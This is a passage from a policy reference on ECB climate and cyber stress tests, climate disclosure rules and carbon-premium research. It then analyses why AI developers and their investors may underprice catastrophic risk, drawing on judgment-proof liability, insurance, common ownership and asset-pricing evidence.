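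These numbers are much larger than 10 basis points, but they are hard to interpret. The ECB published only totals for the whole banking system, so investors would have had to work out each bank's exposure for themselves. Branch locations are also only a rough guide to where a bank's loans are. And because the two dates are the same for every bank, the effect of any other news that hurt banks in hot or flood-prone countries in those weeks could be mistaken for a reaction to physical risk. In July 2022, for example, investors were also worried that Russia might cut off Europe's gas.

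### A stress test for cyberattacks

In 2024 the ECB ran a stress test that is closer to a test of AI risk than the climate exercises are. The scenario was a cyberattack that had already succeeded, and banks had to show they could restore their critical systems from backups within a set time. All 109 banks under the ECB's direct supervision answered a 395-item questionnaire. Supervisors also visited 28 of them to check the answers, and those banks had to carry out a live recovery.

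As with the climate test, the ECB promised that the results would not directly affect capital requirements, and it published nothing about individual banks. But it used the findings in its annual review of each bank, where serious weaknesses could later lead to a higher capital requirement.

In *Disciplining digital risk*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found from confidential supervisory data that banks' security spending rose by about 45 percent on average after the ECB announced the test in March 2023. They also predicted each bank's spending from its size, capital and other characteristics, and classed the half that spent least relative to the prediction in 2020 and 2021 as laggards. The laggards' spending rose 81 percent relative to the others. If the others had kept their spending flat, a laggard spending €10 million a year would have raised that to about €18 million.

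The increase came only from laggards that supervisors had followed up with intensively, giving them detailed findings and repeatedly asking about their data. Laggards that got little attention showed no significant change.

Cybersecurity is also partly an externality. A well-protected bank is less likely to spread an attack to others, but it is not paid for that, so banks tend to spend too little on security. The cyber test is therefore some evidence that a supervisor can make companies spend money on reducing a danger to other people without imposing a capital charge.

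This was easier than with climate for several reasons. A bank can fix its own backups, but it can reduce a borrower's emissions only by persuading the borrower or giving up the business. Better backups also soon benefit the bank that pays for them. Finally, a supervisor can observe whether a recovery succeeds, but can't yet observe whether a loan will be repaid under the carbon price of 2040.

The 81 percent probably overstates the effect of the test. All the banks took it, so the laggards could be compared only with other tested banks. Banks that spend unusually little in one period also tend to spend more in the next, because part of the low figure was temporary, although the researchers found no sign that the laggards were catching up before the announcement. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets security rules for financial firms, had come into force two months earlier,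 and the laggards presumably had the most work to do to comply. Supervisors also didn't choose at random which banks to follow up with. They probably spent more time on the banks with the worst problems, which had the most to fix. The study measures spending, not how quickly a bank recovers, so it's also unclear how much safer the extra money made anyone.

### Information, scrutiny or something else?

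Researchers offer two main explanations for why a test without capital consequences would change lending. The first is that a bank taking part has to find out what its borrowers emit and how they would cope with a carbon price, and it then uses that information. The second is that the bank knows its supervisor is watching and expects trouble later if it does nothing.

If information drives the change, banks with good data and models should respond most, because they can use what they learn. The weakest banks have the most to fear from scrutiny, so they should respond most if scrutiny is the cause. In the climate test, the best performers cut their lending and the others didn't. In the cyber test, the lagging banks raised their spending, but only where supervisors kept following up.

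Both explanations may be right, each for a different test. Banks that did badly in the 2022 climate test had data on their borrowers that was too poor to show them what to change and, at first, little reason to fear a penalty if they didn't. After the cyber test, weak banks had a list of specific faults and a supervisor asking when they would fix them. The ECB later set deadlines and daily penalties, perhaps to give the weaker banks in the climate test a similar push.

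All the banks in the ECB's climate test answered a questionnaire and supplied data on their exposures to high-emitting industries, and 41 of them also projected losses, which took much more work. If the modeling had taught banks something important, the 41 should have changed their lending more, but de Bandt and colleagues found little difference. Collecting the data, or knowing that the ECB would look at it, seems to have had about as much effect as running the scenarios. This suggests that the scenario may not be the essential part of a stress test, which is encouraging for a regulator that has no credible scenario, because a questionnaire and a data request are much easier to produce.

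It is also possible that the climate tests caused little of the change. In 2020 the ECB published a guide to what it expected from banks on climate risk. It had banks assess themselves against the guide in early 2021, sent them individual feedback letters in September 2021, and reviewed their practices again in 2022. De Bandt and colleagues measure the test's effect from a month after the letters went out. Comparing tested with untested banks largely removes the effect of speeches and general guidance, which reach all banks, but not the effect of the letters, which went to the same significant banks that took the test.

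Schreiner and Beyer, in *The impact of ECB Banking Supervision on climate risk and sustainable finance*, avoid the problem by treating everything the ECB did from 2020 onward as a single policy. They found that the significant banks' climate risk ratings improved compared with those of smaller banks, and that they issued more green bonds and did more green lending. This is reasonable evidence that the ECB's efforts as a whole had some effect, but it doesn't show what the stress test contributed. De Bandt and colleagues argue that the test stood out because it made banks examine their exposures in detail. That may be true, but their data can't cleanly separate its effect from that of the letters.

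Government climate policy and the energy crisis are less of a problem for these comparisons, because they affected borrowers at both large and small banks. They could still matter if large banks' polluting clients differed from small banks' clients, for example by using more gas. Gas prices soared soon after October 2021, so a bank that raised its rates for a glassmaker in 2022 may have been worried about the firm's current fuel costs rather than future carbon prices.

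A supervisor could settle much of this by giving every bank the same test and then choosing at random which ones get follow-up visits. Later differences between the two groups would show what the visits add. Some weak banks would go without follow-up for a year or two. Supervisors might find that hard to justify when the risk is a cyberattack, but they could probably accept it when the risk is a carbon price that is decades away.

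## Did climate disclosure rules change how investors price risk?

Climate stress tests inform banks and their supervisors, while disclosure rules inform investors, who might then charge polluting companies more for capital and so give them a reason to pollute less. This doesn't require a supervisor to choose a scenario or set a capital requirement, but it does require companies to disclose more, investors to factor the disclosures into prices, and companies to change what they do in response. Companies that had to report their emissions did cut them, probably by about 8 percent, but economists still disagree about whether investors price emissions at all.

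### From recommendations to law, and partway back

When Mark Carney gave the "tragedy of the horizon" speech, he chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies. A few months later, the board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In June 2017 the task force recommended eleven disclosures, covering governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One asked each company to describe how well its strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2 °C or less, which amounted to a stress test that the company designed and assessed itself.

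Another asked for greenhouse gas emissions, which companies divide into three "scopes". For a cement company, Scope 1 is what comes out of its own kilns and trucks, and Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 is everything else along its value chain, such as emissions from its suppliers' quarries.

In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board turned the recommendations into a standard, IFRS S2. It requires scenario analysis but lets a company choose a method that suits its skills and resources. The standard binds companies only where a government or regulator adopts it, and by late 2026 the large Western jurisdictions had mostly adopted weaker rules than they first planned.

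The UK's listing rules had already adopted the TCFD recommendations on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company could leave something out if it gave a reason (Mondaq, *FCA consultation on the implementation of UK SRS reporting*, 2026). In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed making the UK version of IFRS S2 mandatory, except for Scope 3 (Linklaters, *UK SRS*, 2026). The final rules, which the FCA published in September, instead apply "comply or explain" to the whole standard, for accounting periods starting on or after January 1, 2027 (FCA, *Sustainability reporting requirements*).

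The EU adopted the most demanding disclosure rules and then cut them back the most. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive uses "double materiality", under which a company reports both the harm it does to the climate and the harm climate change could do to it. IFRS S2 covers only effects on the company, so the EU rule comes closer to measuring the externality. The directive originally applied to companies that met two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million of turnover, and €25 million of assets. Since it was amended in February 2026, it has applied only to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million of turnover, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). *CSRD and Omnibus* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Greenstep, cites estimates that about 80 percent of the companies are no longer covered. Many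 of the rest will first report in 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published*.

The US federal rule never took effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in March 2024, suspended it a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). The appeals court then told the SEC to formally reconsider the rule or resume defending it, according to Fenwick's *SEC Launches Formal Rulemaking to Scrap Climate-Related Disclosure Requirements* (2026). On May 29, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding the rule, calling it "a dramatic overreach" of the agency's authority. The agency had apparently not taken a final vote by early December. Under older, general rules, American companies must still disclose climate risks that are material to investors, according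 to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on climate-related financial risk. The laws cover about 1,971 and 2,675 companies respectively, according to court estimates in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). On November 9, 2026, a federal appeals court left SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 requirements in force but found that its Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the right to free speech.

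The first reports were due the next day. They may not be very informative, because companies that weren't collecting the data in December 2024 could send a letter saying so, according to Davis Polk's *CARB defers initial SB 253 reporting deadline* (2026). The lower court still has to decide whether the Scope 3 provision can be separated from the rest of SB 253. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that the whole law could be invalidated if it can't.

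### More disclosure, much of it vague

Companies did disclose more about climate risk. The TCFD's last review, in 2023, covered more than 1,300 large companies. The share making at least five of the eleven recommended disclosures had risen from 18 to 58 percent in two years, but only 4 percent made all eleven. The least common disclosure, made by only about one company in ten, was how resilient the company's strategy would be under different climate scenarios.

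The number of disclosures is a poor measure of their quality. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find and classify the climate passages in annual reports. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), they applied it to reports from companies that had publicly endorsed the TCFD. They concluded that the endorsements were mostly empty talk, and that companies chose to report mainly the information that mattered least.

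Their later paper, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk* (2024), measures how vague companies' climate commitments are. The model finds every paragraph in an annual report that makes a climate commitment, and the report's score is the share of those paragraphs that contain nothing specific. "We are committed to a low-carbon future" is vague, while a promise to cut Scope 1 emissions by 30 percent between 2019 and 2027 is specific. Across more than 14,000 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, companies that joined voluntary disclosure initiatives had higher scores, and companies with higher scores went on to increase their emissions faster. Only direct pressure from investors on particular companies was associated with lower scores. These are correlations, and a company that expects bad publicity may both join an initiative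 and write vaguely. Still, they suggest that an investor who took endorsement of the TCFD as a sign of lower risk would often have been wrong.

Banks show a similar gap between naming a risk and giving numbers for it. The TPI Centre at the London School of Economics assessed 36 of the world's largest banks in 2026 and found that thirty called climate a key risk, but only seven disclosed the accounting assumptions they used to quantify it, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026).

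### Do polluting companies pay more for capital?

If investors worry that a carbon tax will hurt a company, they will pay less for its shares. Suppose a share will be worth $105 in a year. An investor who wants a 5 percent return will pay $100 for it. One who wants 7 percent because the company pollutes will pay only about $98. The extra two percentage points are a carbon premium. It appears in the data as higher average returns on polluters' shares, and it makes it more expensive for them to raise money.

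Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk reported such a premium in *Do investors care about carbon risk?* (2021), which covers American shares from 2005 to 2017. After adjusting for size and other characteristics known to affect returns, they found that a company with Scope 1 emissions one standard deviation higher returned about 1.8 percentage points more a year. For Scope 3 emissions, the difference was about 4 points. Both figures are far above the 10 basis points that tested banks added to loans for new borrowers. Bolton and Kacperczyk later found a premium in most of the world. The premium applied to a company's total emissions, but not to its emissions per dollar of sales.

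Jitendra Aswani, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal challenged this in *Are carbon emissions associated with stock returns?* (2024). Most companies in the data had never disclosed their emissions, so a commercial vendor had estimated them, largely from sales and industry. If the vendor assumes that steelmakers emit 200 tons per million dollars of sales, a steelmaker's estimated emissions rise from 200,000 to 300,000 tons when its sales grow from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, even if it has just installed cleaner furnaces. The higher sales will probably raise its share price too, so estimated emissions will be correlated with returns even if investors ignored emissions. When Aswani and his colleagues used only emissions that companies had reported themselves, the correlation disappeared.

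Bolton and Kacperczyk replied that companies which disclose aren't a typical sample. They also argued that total emissions are the right measure because reaching net zero means eliminating every ton, however much a company sells. The second argument makes economic sense, but it doesn't solve the steelmaker problem.

Timing is also a problem, because emissions figures come out many months after the year they describe. An investor in early 2015 couldn't have known a company's 2014 emissions. In *Carbon returns across the globe* (2025), Shaojun Zhang matched returns only with figures that had already come out. The carbon premium then disappeared worldwide, and in the United States more carbon-intensive companies had recently earned lower returns than others. In *Does the carbon premium reflect risk or mispricing?*, Atilgan, Demirtas, Edmans and Gunaydin found that a good part of the extra return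 came when high emitters announced better profits than expected. This suggests that investors had mispriced those companies, rather than demanded a higher return for carbon risk.

Poor returns for polluters don't prove that there is no premium. *Dissecting green returns* (Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor, 2022) points out that when people become more worried about climate change than expected, clean companies' share prices rise. Clean shares then earn more for several years, even if investors expect them to earn less from then on. Ten or fifteen years of returns may be too few to separate this effect from the premium.

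Options avoid some of this because their prices depend on what investors expect. A put option pays out if a share falls below a set price, so it insures against a crash. Emirhan Ilhan, Zacharias Sautner and Grigory Vilkov found in *Carbon tail risk* (2021) that this insurance costs more for carbon-intensive companies. It became cheaper for those companies after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, when new climate policy looked less likely.

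This is probably the best evidence that investors price some climate risk. The election changed the chance that the government would make the company pay for the damage its carbon dioxide does, but not how much damage each ton does. This suggests that investors were pricing the expected cost of policy, and that publishing the damage gives them little reason to pay less for the shares where they expect no policy.

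None of these studies tests whether disclosure rules created or enlarged a premium. Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier and Benoît Nguyen come closer in *Showing off cleaner hands* (2021). From 2016, French law required insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report on the climate risk of their investments. Those investors cut their holdings of fossil fuel companies' securities by about 40 percent relative to French banks and to investors in other euro-area countries. This greatly changed who owned the securities, but it may not have changed their price by much, since other investors had to buy them.

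### What emissions reporting did to emissions

Since 2013, British law has required listed companies incorporated in the UK to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that these companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their gross margins. For the imaginary cement company that emits 500,000 tons a year, an 8 percent cut would be 40,000 tons.

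The main strength of this study is that it uses independently verified emissions data, which the EU's carbon market requires from factories and power stations. Britain was then part of that market, so the researchers could measure emissions before and after the rule, and a company couldn't produce the result by making its reports more flattering. A weakness is that Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in April 2013, which could explain part of any fall in that industry's emissions.

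Valentin Jouvenot and Philipp Krueger's working paper *Mandatory corporate carbon disclosure* studied the same rule and found a larger drop, of roughly 15 percent. The 8 percent figure seems more reliable because it comes from verified emissions at individual sites.

American evidence is close to the lower figure. Since 2010 large industrial sites have had to report emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. Sorabh Tomar found in *Greenhouse gas disclosure and emissions benchmarking* (2023) that sites cut emissions by 7.9 percent after publication. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang found a 7 percent fall in power plants' emissions rates, but companies that also owned plants too small to report moved some of their emissions to those plants. Studying industrial pollution more broadly, Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu similarly found in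 *Sustainability or greenwashing* (2025) that companies under pressure sold their dirty plants to buyers under less pressure, and that the plants polluted as much as before.

Companies cut emissions even though investors hardly penalized them for emitting. Tomar's explanation is that managers could now compare their sites with competitors' and worried about future regulation. A manager who learns that a rival uses 10 percent less fuel per ton of product has a reason to act even if no shareholder reads the report. The unchanged margins in Britain also suggest that the cuts were cheap. If so, reporting prompted companies to make savings they had overlooked, and it is unlikely to produce expensive cuts that benefit only other people. An 8 percent cut is useful, but companies in the Net Zero 2050 scenario have to eliminate nearly all their emissions.

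### Why tons proved more useful than scenarios

The TCFD recommended both emissions reporting and scenario analysis, but nearly all the measured effects come from emissions reporting. Two hypothetical airlines illustrate why. Each emits 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and publishes a scenario analysis for 2030.

- One assumes a carbon price of $50 a ton and thinks passengers will pay all of it. Its bill is $500 million, its profits don't change, and it describes its strategy as resilient.
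- The other assumes $150 a ton and thinks passengers will pay half. Its bill is $1.5 billion, and it expects to lose $750 million.

An investor who compares the two reports will conclude that the second airline is riskier, when it was only more cautious. Both reports give the same, correct emissions figures. Burning a ton of jet fuel releases about 3.2 tons of carbon dioxide, so an auditor can check the total against the fuel bills. A manager can also compare it with last year's figure or set a target for next year.

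Companies and investors have found scenario analysis difficult. An FCA review of asset managers' TCFD reporting found complaints about missing data and the scenario requirements, according to *FCA proposes alignment with ISSB on climate disclosures*. Under the TCFD, each company picks its own scenarios. Even when supervisors gave banks a common scenario, the banks' loss estimates for the same borrower differed tenfold.

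The California judges made much the same distinction on legal grounds. They treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. The state therefore had to show only a substantial interest and a rule that reasonably fit it, and the court accepted studies showing emissions cuts of about 7 to 8 percent. SB 261, which follows the TCFD framework, requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to judge how climate change should influence their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court held this forces companies to give opinions on a contested political subject. The court also held that the state had other ways to reach its goals.

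The ruling is preliminary, one of the three judges dissented in part, and the law could still change on further appeal. Even so, a state law requiring AI developers to publish their own catastrophe scenarios might face the same objection. A requirement to report past incidents or measured test results would look more like the part the court allowed.

Emissions reporting has limits too. Scope 3 figures are mostly estimates from industry averages, and the court rejected the requirement to report them partly because companies couldn't make them accurate. Investors also can't tell from an airline's emissions how much it stands to lose from a carbon price, or whether its main airport will flood. Scenario analysis tries to estimate these risks, which investors care about most, while emissions reporting measures something easier, but well enough for people to use the results.

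### Disclosure as groundwork for other rules

Defenders of disclosure rules often say the rules always had purposes besides pricing risk. A government can't tax, cap or set standards for emissions it hasn't measured, and a bank can't assess a borrower that publishes nothing. *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that managers of public pension funds told the SEC in August 2026 that mandatory disclosure gives them information they can't always get otherwise.

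The research supports disclosure rules. Economists have argued for years about a carbon premium, largely because most companies' emissions figures were guesses by data vendors. Economists studying the ECB's stress test had to estimate small borrowers' emissions from national averages. After finding so much cheap talk, Bingler and her colleagues concluded that governments should make disclosure compulsory.

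One good reply is that a regulator can collect data without asking companies to publish a view of the future. The EU's carbon market has required companies to report verified emissions from each site since 2005, twelve years before the TCFD's report. The policy created these measurements because companies had to hand over a permit for every ton they emitted. The California court also suggested that the state could regulate emissions directly.

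The other is that the later policy may never come. The SEC now holds that disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules* (2026). An agency that takes this view won't use disclosure as a first step toward anything else. Disclosure is still worth having as groundwork if a later rule could use the figures, such as verified tons of emissions from a named site. It is much harder to see how a regulator could use several thousand companies' separate accounts of their own resilience.

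## Why might AI developers and investors leave catastrophic risk unpriced?

Option prices around the 2016 American election suggest that investors in polluting companies price the chance that a government will make those companies pay more than they price the damage itself. A company can't pay more than it has, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than the developer responsible is worth, so the developer and its shareholders have too little financial reason to prevent one.

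### When the harm is bigger than the company

Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. Shavell also considers an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, because its expected penalty is much smaller than the expected harm. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on running it safely.

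A simplified version of Shavell's model shows how far a company's safety spending can fall below the best level for society. Suppose a company spends x on safety, an accident does harm L, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best spending for society minimizes x + p(x)L. If the company's assets, E, are smaller than L, the company minimizes x + p(x)E instead. It stops spending when another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. If L is ten times E, that dollar would still prevent almost $10 of expected harm. A company with few enough assets spends nothing on safety.

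### A safeguard worth $20 billion that the developer doesn't buy

A hypothetical frontier developer has shares worth $400 billion, and its models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $4 trillion.

- Society's expected cost is p × L, or 1 percent of $4 trillion, which is $40 billion a year.
- The developer's expected cost is at most p times the smaller of L and E, or 1 percent of $400 billion, which is $4 billion a year.

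Suppose that much tighter security around the models would cost $6 billion a year and halve the chance of a catastrophe. This would reduce expected losses by $20 billion a year for society and $2 billion for the developer. A developer that considers only its own costs won't buy the extra security, even though the benefit to society is more than three times the cost.

A regulator's scenario could change the developer's estimates of p and L. The table shows what that would do.

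| What the developer learns | Yearly saving to society | Yearly saving to the developer | Does it pay $6 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $20 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The harm would be $8 trillion | $40 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The yearly chance is 2 percent | $40 billion | $4 billion | No |
| The yearly chance is 4 percent | $80 billion | $8 billion | Yes |

The developer would already lose everything in the catastrophe, so learning that the damage would be twice as bad doesn't change its incentives. Evidence that the catastrophe is more likely changes them only if it puts the chance above 3 percent.

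This makes the climate scenarios an awkward model to copy, because they describe in great detail how bad things could get but don't include probabilities. An AI scenario in the same style would give developers a lot of information about L, which they can ignore, and none about p.

Banks in the climate tests, by contrast, stood to bear the losses themselves. The bank that lent to the imaginary cement company learned that its expected loss on the loan would rise from $200,000 to $800,000 a year. That was far less than its capital, so the information alone gave it a reason to charge more.

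Scenarios could still improve a developer's estimate of how much harm an accident would do, which matters for the many AI accidents that would cost less than the company is worth. If a developer worth $400 billion learns that a likely accident would cost $100 billion instead of $50 billion, its expected cost from that accident doubles, provided it would have to pay. The exercise might also reveal a cheaper safeguard. A developer that found a way to halve the risk for $1.5 billion a year would adopt it without outside pressure, much as British companies made cheap cuts in emissions once they had to measure them.

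The result also depends on what the developer is worth. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its initial public offering on November 18, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. For a developer of that size, halving a 1 percent risk saves $7.5 billion a year, so it would buy the $6 billion safeguard. It would still refuse one that cost $10 billion, even though the safeguard would be worth twice that to society. If its share price fell by half, it would have a financial reason to drop the $6 billion safeguard too, even though its models would be as dangerous as before.

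A high share price does more to deter a developer from taking risks than to compensate victims. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Victims could claim whatever remained of that money. Most of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation is the value investors put on future profits, and nobody would pay much for those after a catastrophe. Shareholders could therefore lose $1.5 trillion while victims recovered a small fraction of that amount.

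### What the courts would make a developer pay

The example assumes strict liability, under which a developer that causes a catastrophe always pays, up to everything it has. Under negligence, the other main rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay full damages, is less of a problem under negligence, because taking reasonable care frees a company from liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

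In the example, suppose the courts would regard the $6 billion safeguard as reasonable care, so that a developer that bought it would face no liability. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent, a developer without the safeguard has an expected liability of 2 percent of $400 billion, or $8 billion a year. It therefore buys the safeguard, which it would not have done under strict liability. The chance of catastrophe above which the developer buys the safeguard falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent.

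That only works if the developer knows what the courts will require, and no court has yet decided what reasonable care means for a model that might help someone build a weapon. A published scenario and a list of safeguards that would have prevented the harm could help define reasonable care. Scenarios may be more useful for this than for showing developers how large the harm would be.

Both rules also depend on victims being able to win in court. In the scenario from the start of this reference, criminals steal a model and shut down hospitals and payment systems for two weeks. A shop that lost two weeks of sales would have trouble suing the developer. American courts generally don't award damages for financial losses caused by carelessness unless the plaintiff was also hurt or its property damaged. The developer would also argue that the criminals caused the harm. From December 9, 2026, EU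 product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not lost sales. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

If victims have only a 50% chance of making the developer pay, its expected cost halves, and the $1.5 trillion developer no longer buys the safeguard. However, shareholders can also lose their money if customers leave or a government closes the company. The formula's upper limit could therefore be about right for the most visible disasters, even where the law is weak. It is probably much too high for harm that is hard to trace to one model.

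### Insurance for a loss that nobody can cover

Insurance could in principle make the developer pay for the risk through a yearly premium. A fair premium for full cover in the original example would be $40 billion a year, and an insurer that could observe the developer's security would lower it by $20 billion in return for the $6 billion safeguard. But the developer would not want to buy the policy, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm above $400 billion, which it would never have to cover without insurance. In Shavell's model, a company in this position that is indifferent to risk buys no cover. Governments can require cover or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these two remedies.

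It is also unclear whether anyone would sell the policy. Anthropic says in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also warns that its current policies may not be enough (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it has promised some customers unlimited compensation (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

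Some insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm from generative AI from the coverage of general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These clauses mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, but they matter for catastrophic risk because an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to study it, inspect the customer or offer a discount for better safeguards.

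### Owners of one company and owners of everything

Limited liability protects shareholders just as bankruptcy protects the company. Someone who invests $10,000 in a developer can lose at most $10,000, however much harm the developer does. Suppose releasing a model early would add $10 billion in profit and a 1 percent chance of the $4 trillion catastrophe. The shareholders of the $400 billion developer would gain $10 billion against an expected loss of $4 billion, which is 1 percent of the developer's value. They should therefore favor the release, even though the expected loss to society as a whole is $40 billion.

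Developers don't capture all the benefits of AI either. If customers would gain more than $30 billion from having the model early, releasing it would be worthwhile for society after all. But that gain wouldn't justify leaving out the safeguard, which would halve the danger and keep the benefits.

Large pension and index funds may have more reason to care about catastrophic risk, because they own shares in nearly every listed company and so also bear the losses that one company inflicts on another. Condon (2021) argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that such investors should rationally want to limit this damage, and that this explains why they have pressed oil companies to cut emissions.

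Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of every listed company, including the developer, and $1 trillion of the $4 trillion in damage would fall on the other companies. The fund would lose $20 billion on the developer and $50 billion on the rest.

- Its share of the cost of the safeguard is 5 percent of $6 billion, or $300 million a year.
- Halving a 1 percent chance of losing $70 billion saves it $350 million a year.

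The fund should therefore want the developer to buy the safeguard. An investor who owned 5 percent of the developer and nothing else would save only $100 million a year, and should oppose the purchase.

Under this argument, scenarios are useful to the fund in a way they aren't to the developer alone. If the fund learns that the damage to other listed companies would be $2 trillion, its saving rises to $600 million a year. A supervisor could estimate that damage with fairly ordinary methods, since this is a test of an investor's portfolio.

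But the fund's interest is a poor substitute for the public's. The other $3 trillion of damage falls on people, governments and unlisted businesses, and deaths don't count as portfolio losses. Condon also doubted that common owners would serve the public overall, writing that "intuition suggests this behavior is not aligned with aggregate social welfare" (quoted in Mormann, 2021, *Deconstructing Shareholder Climate Activism*). Gosling, in *Universal owners and climate change*, proposes two tests for the theory and finds problems with both for climate change. It is uncertain whether holding warming to 1.5 °C would be best for a diversified portfolio, and even if it were, investors may not be able to do much to achieve it.

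The same two questions are at least as hard for AI. A fund that owns the whole market also stands to gain if AI makes other companies more profitable, so it may prefer speed to safety. It may also have little say. The shares Anthropic offered in November were worth $81 billion, about 5 percent of the company, and their buyers would have to persuade the holders of the other 95 percent. Founders and employees often have most of their wealth in one company, so they aren't common owners in Condon's sense.

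### Extinction and the price of a share

Developers and investors have almost no financial reason to price the most extreme catastrophic risks. If AI caused human extinction, no court would award damages and no insurer would pay a claim. Investors couldn't avoid the loss by selling the developer's shares, because every other investment would be worthless too.

Comparing a careful developer's share price with a reckless one's does not show how likely either company is to cause human extinction, because extinction would make all shares worthless. Suppose investors expect a 20 percent chance of extinction before the shares pay out. A developer's share that would otherwise be worth $100 is then worth $80, and a supermarket's share that would otherwise be worth $50 is worth $40, so the first still costs twice as much as the second. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi,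 2025, revised July 2026) derives the general result that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect if the assets still matter by then.

Executives and shareholders have a reason to be careful beyond protecting their assets, because their own lives are also at risk. But each of them has only one life at stake in a decision that affects about eight billion people.

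Extinction risk might still show up in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that people who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and people who expect to be rich have less reason. In both cases they lend less, and interest rates rise. In a standard formula, the long-term real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

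r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of their consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Take ρ as 1 percent, γ as 1 and g as 2 percent. With no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 percent. If people come to expect a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 4 percent. If they instead expect growth of 3 percent, it also rises to 4 percent. With growth of 30 percent a year, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, it would be 31 percent.

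Their evidence for the link between real interest rates and growth comes from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. When they first made the argument in an online post, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the second explanation now looks much more plausible than it did.

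Andrews and Farboodi tested how bond markets react to AI news. They examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and compared how US government bond yields moved around those dates and around randomly chosen ones. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

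This is the opposite of what one would expect if good news about AI made investors think rapid growth or extinction was more likely. On a simple model, the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Neither is an obvious reaction to a better AI model. Other possible explanations are that AI may enrich shareholders at the expense of those who buy safe bonds, send more money to wealthy households that save most of it, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data are not enough to tell which of these is right. The result is fairly robust for such a small sample, and the fall remains when the researchers leave out any two or three releases, although it is not always statistically significant.

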